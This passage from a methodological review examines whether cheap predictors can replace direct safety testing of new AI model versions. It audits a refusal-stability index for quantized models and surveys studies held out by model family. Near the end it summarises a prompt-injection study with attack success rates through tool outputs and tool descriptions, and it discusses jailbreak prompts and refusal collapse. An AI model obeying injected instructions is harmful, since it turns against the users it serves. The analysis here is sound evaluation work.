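The third choice is to abstain from predicting when a model is too unlike the training data. Ecologists have a method for setting the cutoff. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, define a map model's "area of applicability" as the area where its cross-validation error holds on average. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) explains that the method compares each new place's inputs, such as climate and terrain, with those of the most similar training point. If the distance between them is larger than the distances that occurred during cross-validation, the place lies outside the area.

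For a safety predictor, the user should use leave-one-family-out validation to measure the distance from each held-out version to the nearest version in another family, and abstain if a new model is farther away than the largest of these distances. Distances from a random split would be far too small, because nearly every held-out version has a sibling in the training data, so the user would abstain on almost every new family. With only four families, the limit is uncertain because a single unusual family can set it.

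The method can't detect when a signal's relationship to risk has changed. In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, family A had signal values of 1 to 3 and family B had values of 6 to 8. When either family is held out, its versions are between 3 and 5 units from the nearest version in the other. A version of family C with a signal of 4 is 1 unit from family A, so it falls well inside the area of applicability. Yet the lines fitted to A and B predict very different risks for it. The CAST package also counts how many training points lie within the limit, which would at least show how little data supports the prediction.

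A predictor can also abstain when its confidence is low, but that confidence may be unreliable in a new group. Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026), in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, predicted deaths from sepsis in four groups of patients, holding out one group at a time. They used conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible outcomes, chosen so that 90% of the sets should contain the true one. If the set includes both death and survival, the model abstains. In the held-out groups, only 56% of the sets contained the true outcome when the inputs were 7,660 genes, compared with 91% when the inputs were 50 summary scores for groups of related genes.

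That second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a set that contains both outcomes is always right and the model, with an AUC of only 0.56, could hardly tell the patients apart. Coverage returned to about 90% for all the inputs when Shukla and colleagues set the confidence limits using outcomes from the held-out group, which amounts to recalibration.

If users abstain from relying on the predictor, their remaining option is to test the model directly. Direct testing is also the right choice when the harm from missing an unsafe model would outweigh any benefit of running fewer tests.

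### The cost of a missed unsafe version

Suppose a full safety test costs $200 and releasing an unsafe version causes a loss of $10,000. Skipping the test makes sense when a version's risk of being unsafe is below 2%, because the expected loss is then less than $200. This rule works only if the predicted risks are well calibrated. In family C from the earlier table, the predicted number of unsafe versions was 0.40 times the actual number. If every risk in that family were too low by the same factor, a predicted risk of 2% would mean an actual risk of 5%.

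The same costs also determine whether a screen is worth using. Suppose 100 versions arrive from new families and 20 of them are unsafe. The predictor wrongly flags a quarter of the 80 safe versions, and the user fully tests every flagged version and releases the rest. The table compares this with testing all 100 and leaves out the small cost of the quick measurements.

| Recall | Unsafe versions missed | Tests saved | Value of saved tests | Loss from misses | Net result |
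|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 60 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| 95% | 1 | 61 | $12,200 | $10,000 | +$2,200 |
| 90% | 2 | 62 | $12,400 | $20,000 | −$7,600 |
| 70% | 6 | 66 | $13,200 | $60,000 | −$46,800 |

The screen loses money here even with a recall of 90%. It saves 31 tests for each unsafe version it misses, so it saves money overall only if a miss costs less than those tests, which is $6,200. The number of tests saved is a poor measure of success because it goes up as recall gets worse. The result also depends on how common unsafe versions are. If only two of the 100 were unsafe, the same recall would give a net gain of about $12,700.

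A few families with low recall can make the screen lose money overall. At 97% recall, the screen gains about $6,100 per 100 versions. If recall is only 30% in one family out of ten and 97% in the rest, average recall is about 90%, and the screen loses about $7,000 per 100 versions. A validation study with four randomly chosen families would include no low-recall family 66% of the time, and its results would then support using the screen.

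The user can look for bad families by testing some of the versions the predictor cleared. If all 100 versions came from one bad family, the predictor would clear 74 of them, and 14 of those would be unsafe. Testing ten of the 74 at random would find at least one unsafe version about 90% of the time. In a family with 97% recall, ten tests would find one only about 10% of the time. The ten tests cost $2,000, much less than the loss from 14 unsafe releases.

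Medical researchers do a similar calculation with decision curves, which show a model's net benefit at every risk threshold where someone might act. The remission models in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* had a net benefit at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9. With the costs above, a safety screen would have a threshold of 0.02, so a researcher should check the curve there.

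Some losses can't sensibly be given a numerical value. So if a model might help someone build a weapon, a regulator or developer may require a direct test, whatever the predicted risk.

### Evidence from similar models in the EU Code of Practice

European rules already allow some evidence from one model to count for another. Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, so it doesn't apply to most of the small open models in the earlier examples.

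Developers who sign the safety chapter must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the model is already proven comparably safe, or the developer can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. After release, Measure 3.5 of the chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers to give outside evaluators free access to the model unless it counts as a "similarly safe or safer model" for the same risk. Such a model may also be exempt from the duty to publish summaries of its safety reports, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

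Appendix 2.2 of the chapter sets the conditions. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the developer must compare the model with another that has already been shown to comply with the Code, and the evidence must include comparable benchmark performance. The exception in Measure 3.5 applies to each risk separately, so similarity on cyberattack risk wouldn't excuse a developer from outside scrutiny on biological weapons.

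The exception therefore depends on a comparison between two specific models. A safety predictor might support that comparison, but it isn't clear that a low predicted risk would be enough. Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of equal safety, since Kadadekar's compressed Llama kept its text quality while its refusals fell sharply. Measure 3.2, which requires developers to run their own up-to-date evaluations, contains no exception for similar models.

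Two other provisions fit the use of predictors well. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in their assessments, including how accurate similar assessments were in the past. A developer who relied on a predictor could use its record on held-out families to set this margin. Developers must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and they could use the predictor's area of applicability to identify them.

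### What to report

Medical journals have checklists for studies of prediction models. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, which covers models built with regression or machine learning. TRIPOD-Cluster, which *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* explains, has 19 items for data that come in groups, such as hospitals. Both govern what researchers report rather than how they do the study. A version for safety predictors would ask researchers to state:

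- which future models the predictor is for, and which it is not for;
- how they defined the families, which ties between families they found, and which they couldn't check;
- which rows they held out together, and which steps they repeated inside each training set;
- the number of families, base models and rows, the number of unsafe rows in each family, and any rows they excluded;
- the prompts, judge and settings that define the outcome, and any differences between families;
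- ranking, recall, false alarms and calibration for every family, including scores that are undefined;
- the results of simple baselines on the same splits;
- what they recalibrated, how many full tests of the new family that took, and the scores before and after;
- whether they fixed the predictor and the plan before the external test, and who ran it.

They should also publish the predictor, with its weights, cutoff and code. *External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia* could evaluate only 24 of 131 published models for this dangerous complication of pregnancy. Many of the original papers reported their models too poorly for anyone else to apply them, and other models needed measurements that the available data lacked.

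## Worked example: a screen for refusal loss after quantization

Kadadekar's screen for compressed models, published in June 2026, is a good case for a full audit because the scores and refusal changes of all 45 compressed versions are public. Anyone can regroup them by family, add a baseline and check the result by hand. The screen caught every dangerous version in its own study, but users can't infer from that how it would perform on a new model family.

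### The study

Kadadekar asked whether a team that compresses a model can skip safety testing if the model's text quality doesn't drop. The table covers six base models. Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5 1.5B have seven rows each, one for the uncompressed baseline and six for GGUF versions ranging from 8 bits (Q8_0) to about 2 (Q2_K). Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B have six rows each and use the 8-bit version as their baseline, so the table can't show whether 8-bit compression harmed them. Eleven 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions bring the total to 51 rows, or 45 without the baselines.

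Kadadekar paired measures of text quality with measures of safety in 36 ways. In every pairing, the correlation was positive for some base models and negative for others. These mixed signs are weak evidence of a reversal, because chance alone would produce them in nearly every pairing. If quality and safety were unrelated and each of the six correlations were equally likely to be positive or negative, all six signs would match only 3% of the time. Some of the opposing correlations are strong, however. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a self-published report on the same data, puts the correlation between coherence and refusal at 0.77 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and −0.92 for Llama 3.2 3B. Whether or not the relationship really reverses, a team can't infer from good text that a new model still refuses.

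The stronger evidence is a list of ten dangerous rows, in which refusals fell by at least 10 percentage points with little or no loss of quality. In nine of them, quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points. In the tenth, Mistral 7B in Q2_K, it fell by 2.12 points. The table below adds to Kadadekar's list the judge's figures from Banterhearts and the index scores from Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 163*, a self-published follow-up that uses the screen to decide which versions to deploy.

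| Base model | Scheme | Change in text quality | Change in refusals, by keyword | Change in refusals, by AI judge | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 | 0.55 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 | 0.20 |
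| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | Not listed | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | Not listed | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 | 0.11 |

Kadadekar says the main safety labels came from an AI judge, but the refusal losses in the list match Banterhearts' keyword counts. By the judge's count, at least three of the ten rows lost fewer than 10 points and wouldn't qualify as dangerous. Kadadekar had a second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 responses, and reports that none of the ten rows changed category. If the categories are based on keyword counts, agreement between the two judges gives little support for classifying those three rows as dangerous.

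### How the index works

Kadadekar's screen is the Refusal Template Stability Index. Chat models tend to refuse in stock phrases, and Kadadekar observed that versions which lost refusals also began to phrase the remaining ones differently. The index combines four features of a model's refusals:

- the share that begin with the model's most common opening;
- the share of openings that are distinct;
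- the entropy of the openings, which is higher when refusals are spread more evenly over many phrases;
- the average length of a refusal.

For each compressed version, the index takes the size of the change in each feature from the baseline, ignoring its direction. It rescales these changes so that the smallest in the table becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, then computes a weighted sum:

index = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

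Here φ is a rescaled change and w is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and each is proportional to the strength of the correlation between that feature's change and the loss of refusals. Correlations from an earlier 41-row table, in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), would give weights of 0.23, 0.32, 0.18 and 0.27, in the order of the list. With these weights, a version with the table's largest change in distinct openings and the smallest change in every other feature would score 0.32.

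Scores below 0.10 count as low risk, those from 0.10 to just under 0.40 as moderate, and those of 0.40 or more as high. Kadadekar sends every version scoring 0.10 or above to direct safety testing, which covers 22 of the 45 rows.

Two parts of this formula could cause problems on a new family. The formula ignores the direction of change, so a model that starts refusing more uniformly can score as high as one whose refusals are deteriorating. The rescaling also makes each score depend on the other rows in the table. If a new family contained a much larger change than any so far and the user recalculated the range, every other row's score would fall while the cutoffs stayed the same.

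The features are also unreliable when few refusals remain. In the data behind the scores, only one of Phi-2 GPTQ's 100 responses counted as a refusal. A single refusal has a distinct opening by definition, so the feature for distinct openings jumped by 93 points. Banterhearts lists the opening as "answer 1 research and identify", which doesn't look like a refusal. The score of 0.62 is a correct warning, but it is based on the style of one response.

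### What ten out of ten rests on

The 0.10 cutoff flagged all ten dangerous rows, and still did so in Kadadekar's leave-one-out test. The 0.40 cutoff would have flagged only three.

Leave-one-out didn't test the choice of features or the cutoffs, because both came from the full table. The 0.10 cutoff falls in a narrow gap: the lowest-scoring dangerous row, Mistral 7B in Q2_K, scores 0.107, and the highest score below the cutoff is 0.088. Catching that Mistral row is the index's only advantage over its best single feature, the change in distinct openings, which caught the other nine dangerous rows and sent about as many rows to testing. The plain change in refusal rate caught eight dangerous rows.

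For each left-out row, the training data also included six or seven other versions of the same base model. Kadadekar advises recalibrating the index elsewhere. Chimeraforge goes further and identifies leakage between versions of the same family, and between rows with the same quantization scheme, as the largest gap in the evidence.

The counts show the leakage between schemes. All ten dangerous rows use AWQ, GPTQ, Q2_K or Q3_K_S, which together account for 23 of the 45 rows. The index flagged 21 of those 23 rows and only one of the other 22. A team that tested every version in those four schemes would also have caught all ten dangerous rows, with one more test than the index required.

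That rule was chosen after seeing the results, so it needs its own held-out test. Suppose that, for each family, the team flags a scheme only if it produced a dangerous row in at least one of the other three. This rule catches nine of the ten dangerous rows and flags 21 rows in total. It misses Llama 3.2 1B in Q3_K_S because no other family had a dangerous row in that scheme.

### The same rows by family

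Chimeraforge's table gives each row's index score and change in refusal rate, which is enough to calculate an AUC for each family. The calculations below appear in neither publication. They require some caution because the report is inconsistent about how many rows lost at least 5 percentage points of refusals. Its text mentions 17, its breakdown by base model adds up to 19, and its full table contains 18.

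Counting all 18 rows as positive gives 486 pairs of one positive and one negative row. The index ranks the positive row higher in 413 of them, for a pooled AUC of 0.85. Chimeraforge reports 17 positive rows and an AUC of 0.8445, and both figures can be reproduced by counting Qwen2.5 7B in Q2_K as negative. That row is one of four listed at exactly the threshold of −5 points. Counting all four as negative would leave 14 positive rows and a pooled AUC of 0.86, so the discrepancy hardly affects the result.

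The next table gives the results within each family. For the scheme lookup, the baseline described earlier, a row's score here is the share of same-scheme versions in the other three families that lost at least 5 points.

| Family | Rows that lost 5 points or more | AUC of index | AUC of scheme lookup | Caught at 0.40 | Caught at 0.10 | False alarms at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4 of 15 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 11 |
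| Llama | 5 of 16 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 11 |
| Phi | 5 of 7 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Mistral | 4 of 7 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

The index ranks versions well in every family, but the 0.40 cutoff doesn't correspond to the same loss of refusal in each. It ranks Mistral's versions perfectly, yet none of Mistral's four positive rows reaches 0.40. Mistral's AWQ version lost 22 of the 29 points of refusal the model had before quantization and scored 0.27, while Qwen2.5 7B's AWQ version lost 4 points and scored 0.44. A team that tested only high-risk versions would have tested the Qwen model and released the Mistral one untested. The 0.10 cutoff works better here, and the three positive rows it missed lost only 5 to 7 points each.

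The index was tested on the same four families used to set its weights, ranges and cutoffs, so its results here are not held out. A proper test would refit the weights and ranges without each family in turn, but the published table lacks the four features needed to do that. The scheme lookup, by contrast, scores each family using only data from the other three.

Even with this advantage, the index isn't clearly better. Its average AUC across the four families is 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the lookup, a gain of 0.05 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.13. The lookup's results depend on how it scores a scheme. If it uses the average change in refusals instead of the share of positive rows, its AUCs become 0.86, 0.77, 0.60 and 0.75, partly because one Llama version that gained 38 points makes Q3_K_S look safe.

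The lookup has no information about a scheme absent from the training data, so its AUC there is 0.5. The index can still score versions in that scheme, which could make it useful for new schemes. One way to test this is to compare only rows that share a scheme, since the lookup can't distinguish between them. There are 41 such pairs of a positive and a negative row, and the index orders 31 of them (76%) correctly. This suggests that the index measures something beyond the scheme, at least for this outcome.

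### A different outcome changes the comparison

Kadadekar's paper and Chimeraforge's table differ on some rows. The AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B lost 23 points of refusal in the paper but gained 15 in the table.

The difference probably comes from the prompts. The safety battery contains 100 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench and 120 jailbreak prompts, according to Banterhearts. The paper's refusal rates are all multiples of 1/220, which matches the two sets combined, while the table's are whole percentages, which matches AdvBench alone. If so, subtracting the AdvBench refusals from the paper's totals gives the refusals on jailbreak prompts. The AWQ version refused 68 of the 100 plain requests, up from 53, but 50 of the 120 jailbreak prompts, down from 115. The table's outcome leaves out the drop on jailbreak prompts, which a user would want to know about.

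On the paper's measure, 18 rows again lost at least 5 points, though not the same 18.

| Family | Rows that lost 5 points or more | AUC of index | AUC of scheme lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 7 of 15 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Llama | 7 of 16 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Phi | 1 of 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 3 of 7 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

On the outcome that the paper uses to define danger, the lookup does slightly better on average than the index, at 0.96 versus 0.94. Among rows that share a scheme, the index orders only 12 of 21 pairs correctly, which is close to guessing. So on this outcome, the index mostly detects which scheme was used.

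Both outcomes rely on keyword matching, which misses many refusals. It finds that the Mistral baseline refuses 24% of the harmful prompts, compared with 91% according to an AI judge. Llama 3.2 3B's apparent 38-point gain in Q3_K_S is probably a change of wording too, since the judge classified every response from both that version and the baseline as a refusal.

This matters more for the index than for most predictors because Chimeraforge computes the index's four features from the same responses that determine the refusal rate. If compression changes a model's phrasing so that its refusals no longer match the keyword list, the index rises as the measured refusal rate falls, even if the model withholds as much as before. Holding out a family can't reveal this problem, as with the shared judge discussed earlier.

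The overlap also limits how much testing the screen saves. To compute the index, evaluators must run the basic refusal test, collecting the model's responses to a set of harmful requests and counting the refusals. They can skip only the jailbreak prompts and the rest of the battery.

The AI judge's labels avoid the keyword problem and are available for 41 of the 45 rows. By these labels, nine of the 41 rows lost at least 5 points, and all nine use AWQ, GPTQ or Q2_K. The 0.10 cutoff flags these nine rows along with nine others, so it requires 18 tests. A rule that flags every row using one of those three schemes also catches all nine but requires 13 tests, and the same three schemes are identified whichever of the four families is left out.

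The scheme rule is also confounded. Banterhearts acknowledges that the AWQ and GPTQ versions ran on a different inference engine from the GGUF ones, so some of the apparent harm from AWQ and GPTQ could come from the engine or its settings. A split by family wouldn't expose this either.

### How much the record proves

Kadadekar gives a lower bound of 0.72 for the screen's recall, using the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. When all n cases are successes, the lower end of the 95% interval is

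n / (n + 1.96²)

For ten rows, the bound is 10/13.84, or 0.72. This calculation assumes independent rows, but these come from only five base models in four families, and three are from Llama 3.2 1B. For a claim about new families, the unit is the family. The screen caught every dangerous row in all four families, which gives 4/7.84, or 0.51. (The one-sided bound for four successes given earlier was 0.47.) But these families were also used to build the screen, so 0.51 would apply only to a perfect leave-one-family-out result, and nobody has published one.

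### What other studies found about quantization and refusal

Other recent studies suggest that a quantization scheme doesn't always do the same damage, so a team may need the index as well as the lookup.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, using hypotheses registered in advance. The same 4-bit method had opposite effects on two of them. It made Llama 3.2 3B more cautious, reducing its compliance with 400 jailbreak prompts from 45.0% to 34.8%. Qwen2.5 3B changed little on those prompts, but when Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant reply, the quantized version continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% before quantization.

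To find out why, Kaya altered the original weights in other ways. Random changes of the same size as the rounding error had almost no effect on average. Reversing the sign of the error reversed the shift in behavior, and doubling the error made the shift larger. The effect therefore depends on how a tool rounds a particular model's weights, which you can't tell from the number of bits or the scheme's name. For example, Kaya's AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B didn't reproduce the shift toward caution, while refusal fell by 23 points in Kadadekar's AWQ version of the same model. The studies used different tools and prompts, so the results may not contradict each other, but a lookup would treat both versions as the same case.

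Kaya also shows how noisy individual labels are. In the prefilled test, an 8-bit version received a different safety label from the original on 3% to 10% of prompts, although its predictions on ordinary text were practically unchanged and its overall rate of harmful replies didn't shift significantly. Kaya recommends comparing each compressed version with its original on the same prompts, and including an 8-bit version to show how much change is ordinary. By that standard, a cutoff of a 5-point loss on 100 prompts is close to the noise.

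*Jagged Robustness* reports another case where AWQ did little harm. Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7% of unsafe requests before compression, 11.0% with AWQ and 19.0% with a plain 4-bit method called INT4. With 300 prompts, these differences could be chance. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate rose from 57% to 60% with AWQ and to 78% with INT4. But 42% of its INT4 responses were incoherent, so the INT4 increase is partly because the model could no longer write a proper refusal. A lookup based on Kadadekar's table would rate AWQ as one of the most dangerous schemes and have no entry for INT4.

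Developers can also save memory without changing the weights by compressing the KV cache, which stores what a model has computed from the text so far. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compressed this cache in 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights and found sudden losses of refusal. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3%.

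Measurements inside the network haven't so far replaced direct tests of refusal. Kadadekar tried four such measurements on 17 versions. One checked the direction in the activations that controls refusal, which was nearly unchanged in every compressed version, including those whose refusals had collapsed. Kaya found that rounding errors shifted activations along this direction whether or not a version's behavior changed.

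An index based on what a model writes could in principle work for any of these methods, because calculating it doesn't require knowing how the model was compressed. That is the best argument for developing the index further, but none of these studies tested it.

### The test that would settle it

The evidence supports using the index, with the 0.10 cutoff, to flag new versions of these six base models for testing. It doesn't support skipping tests when the score is low, even for these models, and Kadadekar agrees that a low score doesn't establish that a version is safe. The index has no held-out result for a new family, and a list of four scheme names does about as well on the existing data.

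The file behind Chimeraforge's table contains the four features for all 45 rows, so anyone with the file could leave out each family in turn, refit the weights and ranges, and choose the cutoff using only the other three families, without new experiments. This would show whether the ten out of ten holds when the data are split by family, though the test would still rely on the same prompts, keyword list and engines.

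Chimeraforge plans a larger study with at least six families and eight schemes, about 75,000 responses and three AI judges. It would keep at least one family and one scheme out of the calibration, which would in principle provide the missing test on unseen families and schemes. But one or two held-out families would still prove little, given the bounds calculated earlier.

For a decisive test, researchers would freeze the index, including its ranges and the 0.10 cutoff, and apply it to base models from at least ten developers absent from the table. They would quantize each model with the familiar schemes and at least one new one, and run every version on the same engine, to separate the effect of a new family from that of a new scheme. They would compute the index from one set of prompts and measure refusals on another, reporting plain requests and jailbreaks separately. A judge model from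 an unrelated family would label the responses, and people would check a sample.

They would then compare the index with the scheme lookup and with the plain change in refusal rate on the index's own prompts, allowing each method the same number of full safety tests. The index is worth using on new families if it catches more of the dangerous versions than either of the other methods.

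## What held-out-family tests of safety predictors have found

Few researchers have tested a safety predictor on model families absent from its training data. Kadadekar's refusal screen hasn't been tested this way, but three other studies from 2026 included such a test. The first predicted where AI agents are most open to attack, the second which harmful prompts a model will answer, and the third whether a model has deteriorated after training on its own output. In the first two, a simple rule did better on new families than the predictor. In the third, the predictor scored well, but a single feature scored almost as well. Other studies report high scores that readers could mistake for evidence about new families. In these studies, either the test models had relatives in the training data or the held-out groups weren't models.

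### A model's own record and its family's

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The instructions can be in a tool's output or its description, and many models are far more vulnerable to one than to the other. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool outputs and 74.6% of the time through descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%, respectively. A tester who can check only one of the two places would like to know in advance which is riskier.

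The study covers 13 models from six families on four sets of tasks: banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work. Sakib and colleagues predicted the riskier place for a model on one set of tasks by averaging the same model's results on the other three. The predictions were right for 76.9% of the 52 combinations of model and task set, with a 95% interval of 59.6% to 92.3%. This is evidence about known models on new tasks. Always choosing tool outputs as the riskier place would have been right for 34 of the 52 combinations, or 65%. That count treats the three ties as favoring tool outputs, which is necessary to reproduce the 76.9%.

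For new families, the study instead reports the attack success rate at the place the tester chose. A higher rate means a better choice, because the tester is looking for weaknesses.

| How the tester chooses the place | Attack success there |
|---|---|
| Always tool outputs | 37.5% |
| Always tool descriptions | 31.5% |
| Average of the other families | 30.5% |
| Average of the model's family, including its own results elsewhere | 41.7% |
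| The model's own results on the other tasks | 44.0% |
| One pair of trials on the model and task in question | 41.3% |
| Five pairs of trials | 44.1% |
| Best possible choice every time | 46.5% |

Choosing by the average of the other families did worse than always testing tool outputs, and the published results for each model show that the whole loss came from OpenAI. For each of the other five families, the average favored tool outputs, so the rule made the same choice as the baseline. For OpenAI, the average came from the eight models in the other families, which had a success rate of 37.0% through outputs and 38.6% through descriptions. Descriptions were ahead only because of Gemini 3 Flash. The rule therefore chose descriptions for all five OpenAI models, and the success rate on those models fell from 38.2% to 20.1%. One wrong choice is weak evidence that other families' averages are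 harmful, but the results contain no evidence that they help.

The 41.7% doesn't by itself show that relatives are informative, because the family average includes the model's own results on other tasks. Gemini 3 Flash is the only Google model in the study, so its family average consists entirely of its own results, and it accounts for more than the entire gain over the baseline. If we predict each model from its siblings alone, the ten models that have siblings average 38.7%, slightly less than the 39.5% from always testing tool outputs. Sibling results give the wrong prediction for GPT-5.4, for example. The other four OpenAI models were all more vulnerable through tool outputs, but no attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded that way, while 29.4% succeeded through descriptions.

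The model's own record was more useful, with a gain of 6.6 points, but the interval runs from −1.5 to 18.2. All of the gain came from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, which were more vulnerable through descriptions on every set of tasks. A single pair of trials, one in each place, did almost as well as the family average that included the model's own results, and five pairs did as well as the model's full record on other tasks.

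Models from the same family can differ just as sharply on other outcomes. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, asked 20 models from seven families whether they would stand by each of their answers. Three models' responses were no use for telling right answers from wrong ones, though all three had siblings whose responses were useful. A predictor that judged DeepSeek-R1 by its sibling DeepSeek V3.2 would have been badly wrong, because the AUC was 0.651 for V3.2 but 0.031 for R1, which mostly stood by its wrong answers and withdrew its right ones.

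### Hard prompts are hard for most families

A different kind of lookup did carry over to new families. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, 2026) gave 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations and collected 1.9 million responses. The configurations came from 16 models in five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), with most models run at several levels of output randomness. The task was to predict whether a configuration would respond safely to a given prompt in a given language.

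Their predictor uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of answers. Here the test-takers are model configurations and a safe response counts as a correct answer:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The configuration's general robustness is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The difficulty has three parts: β for the prompt, γ for the language, and τ for any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The factor α is larger for prompts that separate safe configurations from unsafe ones more sharply. The function σ turns the result into a probability.

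The main baseline was a lookup table. Its prediction for each prompt in each language is the share of responses that were safe across the training configurations. The table below gives the AUC of each method under three splits.

| Method | Random fifth held out | One language held out | One family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each configuration's average | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |
| Prompt-and-language lookup | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
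| Fitted model without τ | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| Full fitted model | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |

A researcher who used only the random split would choose the fitted model, which would be the wrong choice for a new family. The random split leaves many close relatives of the test responses in the training data, including the same model's responses to the same prompt at other randomness settings. When a whole family is held out, the fitted model has no responses from which to estimate that family's θ. The lookup doesn't use θ, so its performance drops little. Its lead of 0.029 is an average over only five families and could easily change with a different set.

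The fitted model beat the lookup on new languages, but the lookup is a weak baseline there. It has no entries for a language absent from the training data, so its AUC has to be 0.5. A lookup by prompt alone, averaged over the nine training languages, would be a fairer baseline, but Zhang and colleagues didn't include one. Their result still shows that prompt difficulty and model robustness carry over between languages.

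The lookup gives every configuration the same score for a given prompt, so its AUC of 0.863 on new families comes from ranking prompts and doesn't show which families are safe. DeepSeek's configurations gave unsafe responses about 3% of the time and Grok's between 5% and 28%, yet the lookup would make the same predictions for both if trained on the same data. A tester could use it to decide which prompts to try first on a new family, but not to decide whether the family needs testing.

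### Measuring change from a model's own starting point

The best score on unseen families is for detecting model degradation, which isn't a safety outcome. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) repeatedly trained small language models on their own output and tried to detect degradation from the words in the generated text. A model counted as degraded once its perplexity on a human-written book had at least doubled from its starting value.

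The data are 660 text samples from three families: GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2. The predictor combines two features of the text, such as the number of distinct words and how evenly the model uses them. Srivastava held out each family in turn and chose the pair of features by nested validation on the other two. The two simple baselines were the size of the change in vocabulary since the start and the number of training rounds, which requires no text.

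| Held-out family | AUC of fitted predictor | AUC of vocabulary change | AUC of training rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.871 | 0.888 | 0.778 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.936 | 0.838 | 0.885 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| Average | 0.935 | 0.908 | 0.855 |

The fitted predictor clearly beats the vocabulary baseline in only one family. Its average gain is 0.027, with a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.18. Models tend to get worse with each training round, so the number of rounds does well as a baseline, and part of every score comes from telling early samples from late ones. Srivastava ran this analysis after inspecting all three families and describes it as a sensitivity check.

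Srivastava also held out one experimental setting at a time, such as one model trained in one language. The fitted predictor's average AUC was 0.897, lower than when whole families were held out, although this test should be easier because the training data can include other settings from the same family. The comparison doesn't show that new families are easier than new settings, because the two averages cover different groups of samples and the predictor scored only 0.194 in one setting. In the same test, the vocabulary baseline scored 0.970 and the number of rounds scored 0.908.

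A further test, on 15 runs of another model, Pythia, shows that a pooled AUC can mislead even within a single model. A score based on changes in the same word statistics had an AUC of 0.944. It correctly ordered all 30 pairs of runs that used different sampling methods to generate their training text, but only four of the six pairs that used the same method. Most of the pooled AUC therefore came from telling the sampling methods apart.

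A detector that works across families can also fail when models change for a new reason. Srivastava applied a fixed alarm rule, based on the same kind of word statistics, to five GPT-2 runs trained on their own output and five trained on human text for the same number of steps. The alarm went off for all ten, although none of the five trained on human text had degraded by the study's definition. Holding out a family wouldn't reveal this weakness if every family in the data had gone through the same kind of training.

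### High scores without a held-out family

Helm and colleagues studied by far the most families, with 82 models from 24 providers, but never held out a provider. They split the 79 models with complete answers at random, so if a test model had three others from the same provider in the collection, there was a 96% chance that at least one of them was in the training set.

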